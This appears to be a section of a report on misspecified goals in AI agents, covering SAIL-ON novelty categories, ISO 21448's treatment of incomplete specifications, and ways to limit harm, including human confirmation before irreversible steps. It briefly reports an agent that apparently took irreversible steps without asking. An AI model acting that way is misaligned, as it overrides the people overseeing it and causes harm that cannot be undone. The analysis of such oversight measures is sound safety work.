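SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, lists eight kinds of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) explain in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that "goals" mainly means the goals of other agents. A change to the tested agent's own goal may count if a teammate communicates it or the agent can see that its reward has changed. For example, the change would count if a person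 told a kitchen robot to make a parfait instead of a smoothie, but not if the person silently changed their mind.

Their formal definition is wider and covers any change to the function that scores performance. A benchmark could therefore include goal changes the agent can't observe, although no agent could respond correctly without some evidence of them. *NovGrid* (2022), a set of grid worlds for testing responses to novelty, excludes goal changes. It acknowledges that they matter in the real world but treats them as closer to learning many tasks over a lifetime.

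*NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tests, gives SAIL-ON's definition of novelty as a situation that violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world. A goal that was wrong from the start may not violate any such assumption. The robot that makes poor tea in a familiar kitchen encounters nothing new, so even an excellent novelty detector would not flag the failure.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) examines an agent's successful runs for assumptions it relied on, then builds new environments in which they are false. Testers could check goals the same way. If a tea-making robot has succeeded only in kitchens with one kind of tea, testers could add a second kind and ask people whether they still liked the result.

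### How ISO 21448 treats an incomplete specification

Car makers already have a standard that separates a faulty system from an inadequate specification. Engineers using the older ISO 26262 assume that the function they are building is safe as specified, and look for electrical, electronic and software faults that could make the car depart from that specification. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers harm that cars can cause without any such fault.

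The standard covers both performance limits, such as a sensor with too short a range, and "insufficiency of specification". In one of its examples, an incomplete rule for adaptive cruise control leaves the car too close to the vehicle in front. In another, a car can't handle an uncommon road sign because the sign isn't in the specification. Either gap can remain harmless until a triggering condition occurs, such as the car reaching that sign.

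This is close to the idea of a misspecified goal, but the terms differ. ISO defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", meaning what the developer wrote down, and adds in a note that drivers may expect something else. A gap counts only if it contributes to unreasonable risk. A driverless taxi that travels safely to the wrong address has a misspecified goal, but the standard is not meant to prevent that kind of error.

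BSI's *Driving safety forward* explains that engineers use verification to test known weaknesses under the conditions that trigger them, and validation to search for unknown triggering conditions. A validation target might be a long test drive without any hazardous behaviour. To show with 95% confidence that such behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 hours, a car would need to drive for about 30,000 hours without an incident, in conditions that match real use. The standard therefore also requires attention to problems after the car is on sale. ISO currently lists the standard for revision.

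### Limiting the damage from a wrong goal

If engineers can't be sure that an agent's goal is correct, they can limit the harm an error would cause. The common methods have different drawbacks.

| Response | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating conditions | Jobs the agent has to refuse | Goals that are wrong in ordinary conditions |
| Reversible actions | Storage, delays and repairs | Harm that nobody notices in time |
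| A question before an irreversible step | People's time and attention | Approval without careful checking |
| A safe default | Unfinished jobs | Errors that raise no alarm |

Limiting a system to a narrower range of conditions leaves fewer ways to satisfy a goal badly, but users may ignore the limits. ISO gives the example of a driver who turns on a motorway system in a city, where the car doesn't react to a stop sign. Designers can also overlook a condition that matters. In their survey of side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues report that one danger of a robot vacuum cleaner emerged only after people began using it in Asia, where it caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor.

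Making actions reversible is often the easiest response in software, where a system can keep deleted files for a few days. The system doesn't need to know what the person wanted, but someone has to discover the mistake while they can still undo it. Reversibility is less useful for physical work. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a person can repaint a marked wall, even if the robot can't, but nobody can restore a broken vase.

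Asking a person to confirm irreversible steps can prevent some serious errors. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs, 200 of them include an irreversible step, and 20 of those 200 have the wrong goal. If the agent asks before each irreversible step, and people catch errors as often as the web agent's reviewers, who found 13 of 24, they will stop about 11 of the 20 errors. That is about one error caught for every 18 questions, and about nine serious errors remain. More specific questions might improve this, but the agent also has to know when to ask, and the PocketOS agent apparently didn't. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend permission checks that the agent can't waive.

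A safe default is what an agent does when it can't continue. For a car, ISO 21448 calls the resulting state a minimal risk condition, which reduces the danger when the car can't complete its trip. A default helps mainly when the agent recognises that it is uncertain about its goal, because an agent that is confident in the wrong goal has no reason to use it. Even then, caution can leave the job undone. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road and stayed there because the birds didn't move. Engineers solved this by letting the cars edge forward to startle the birds, so they had to decide when a car may safely approach something in its path.
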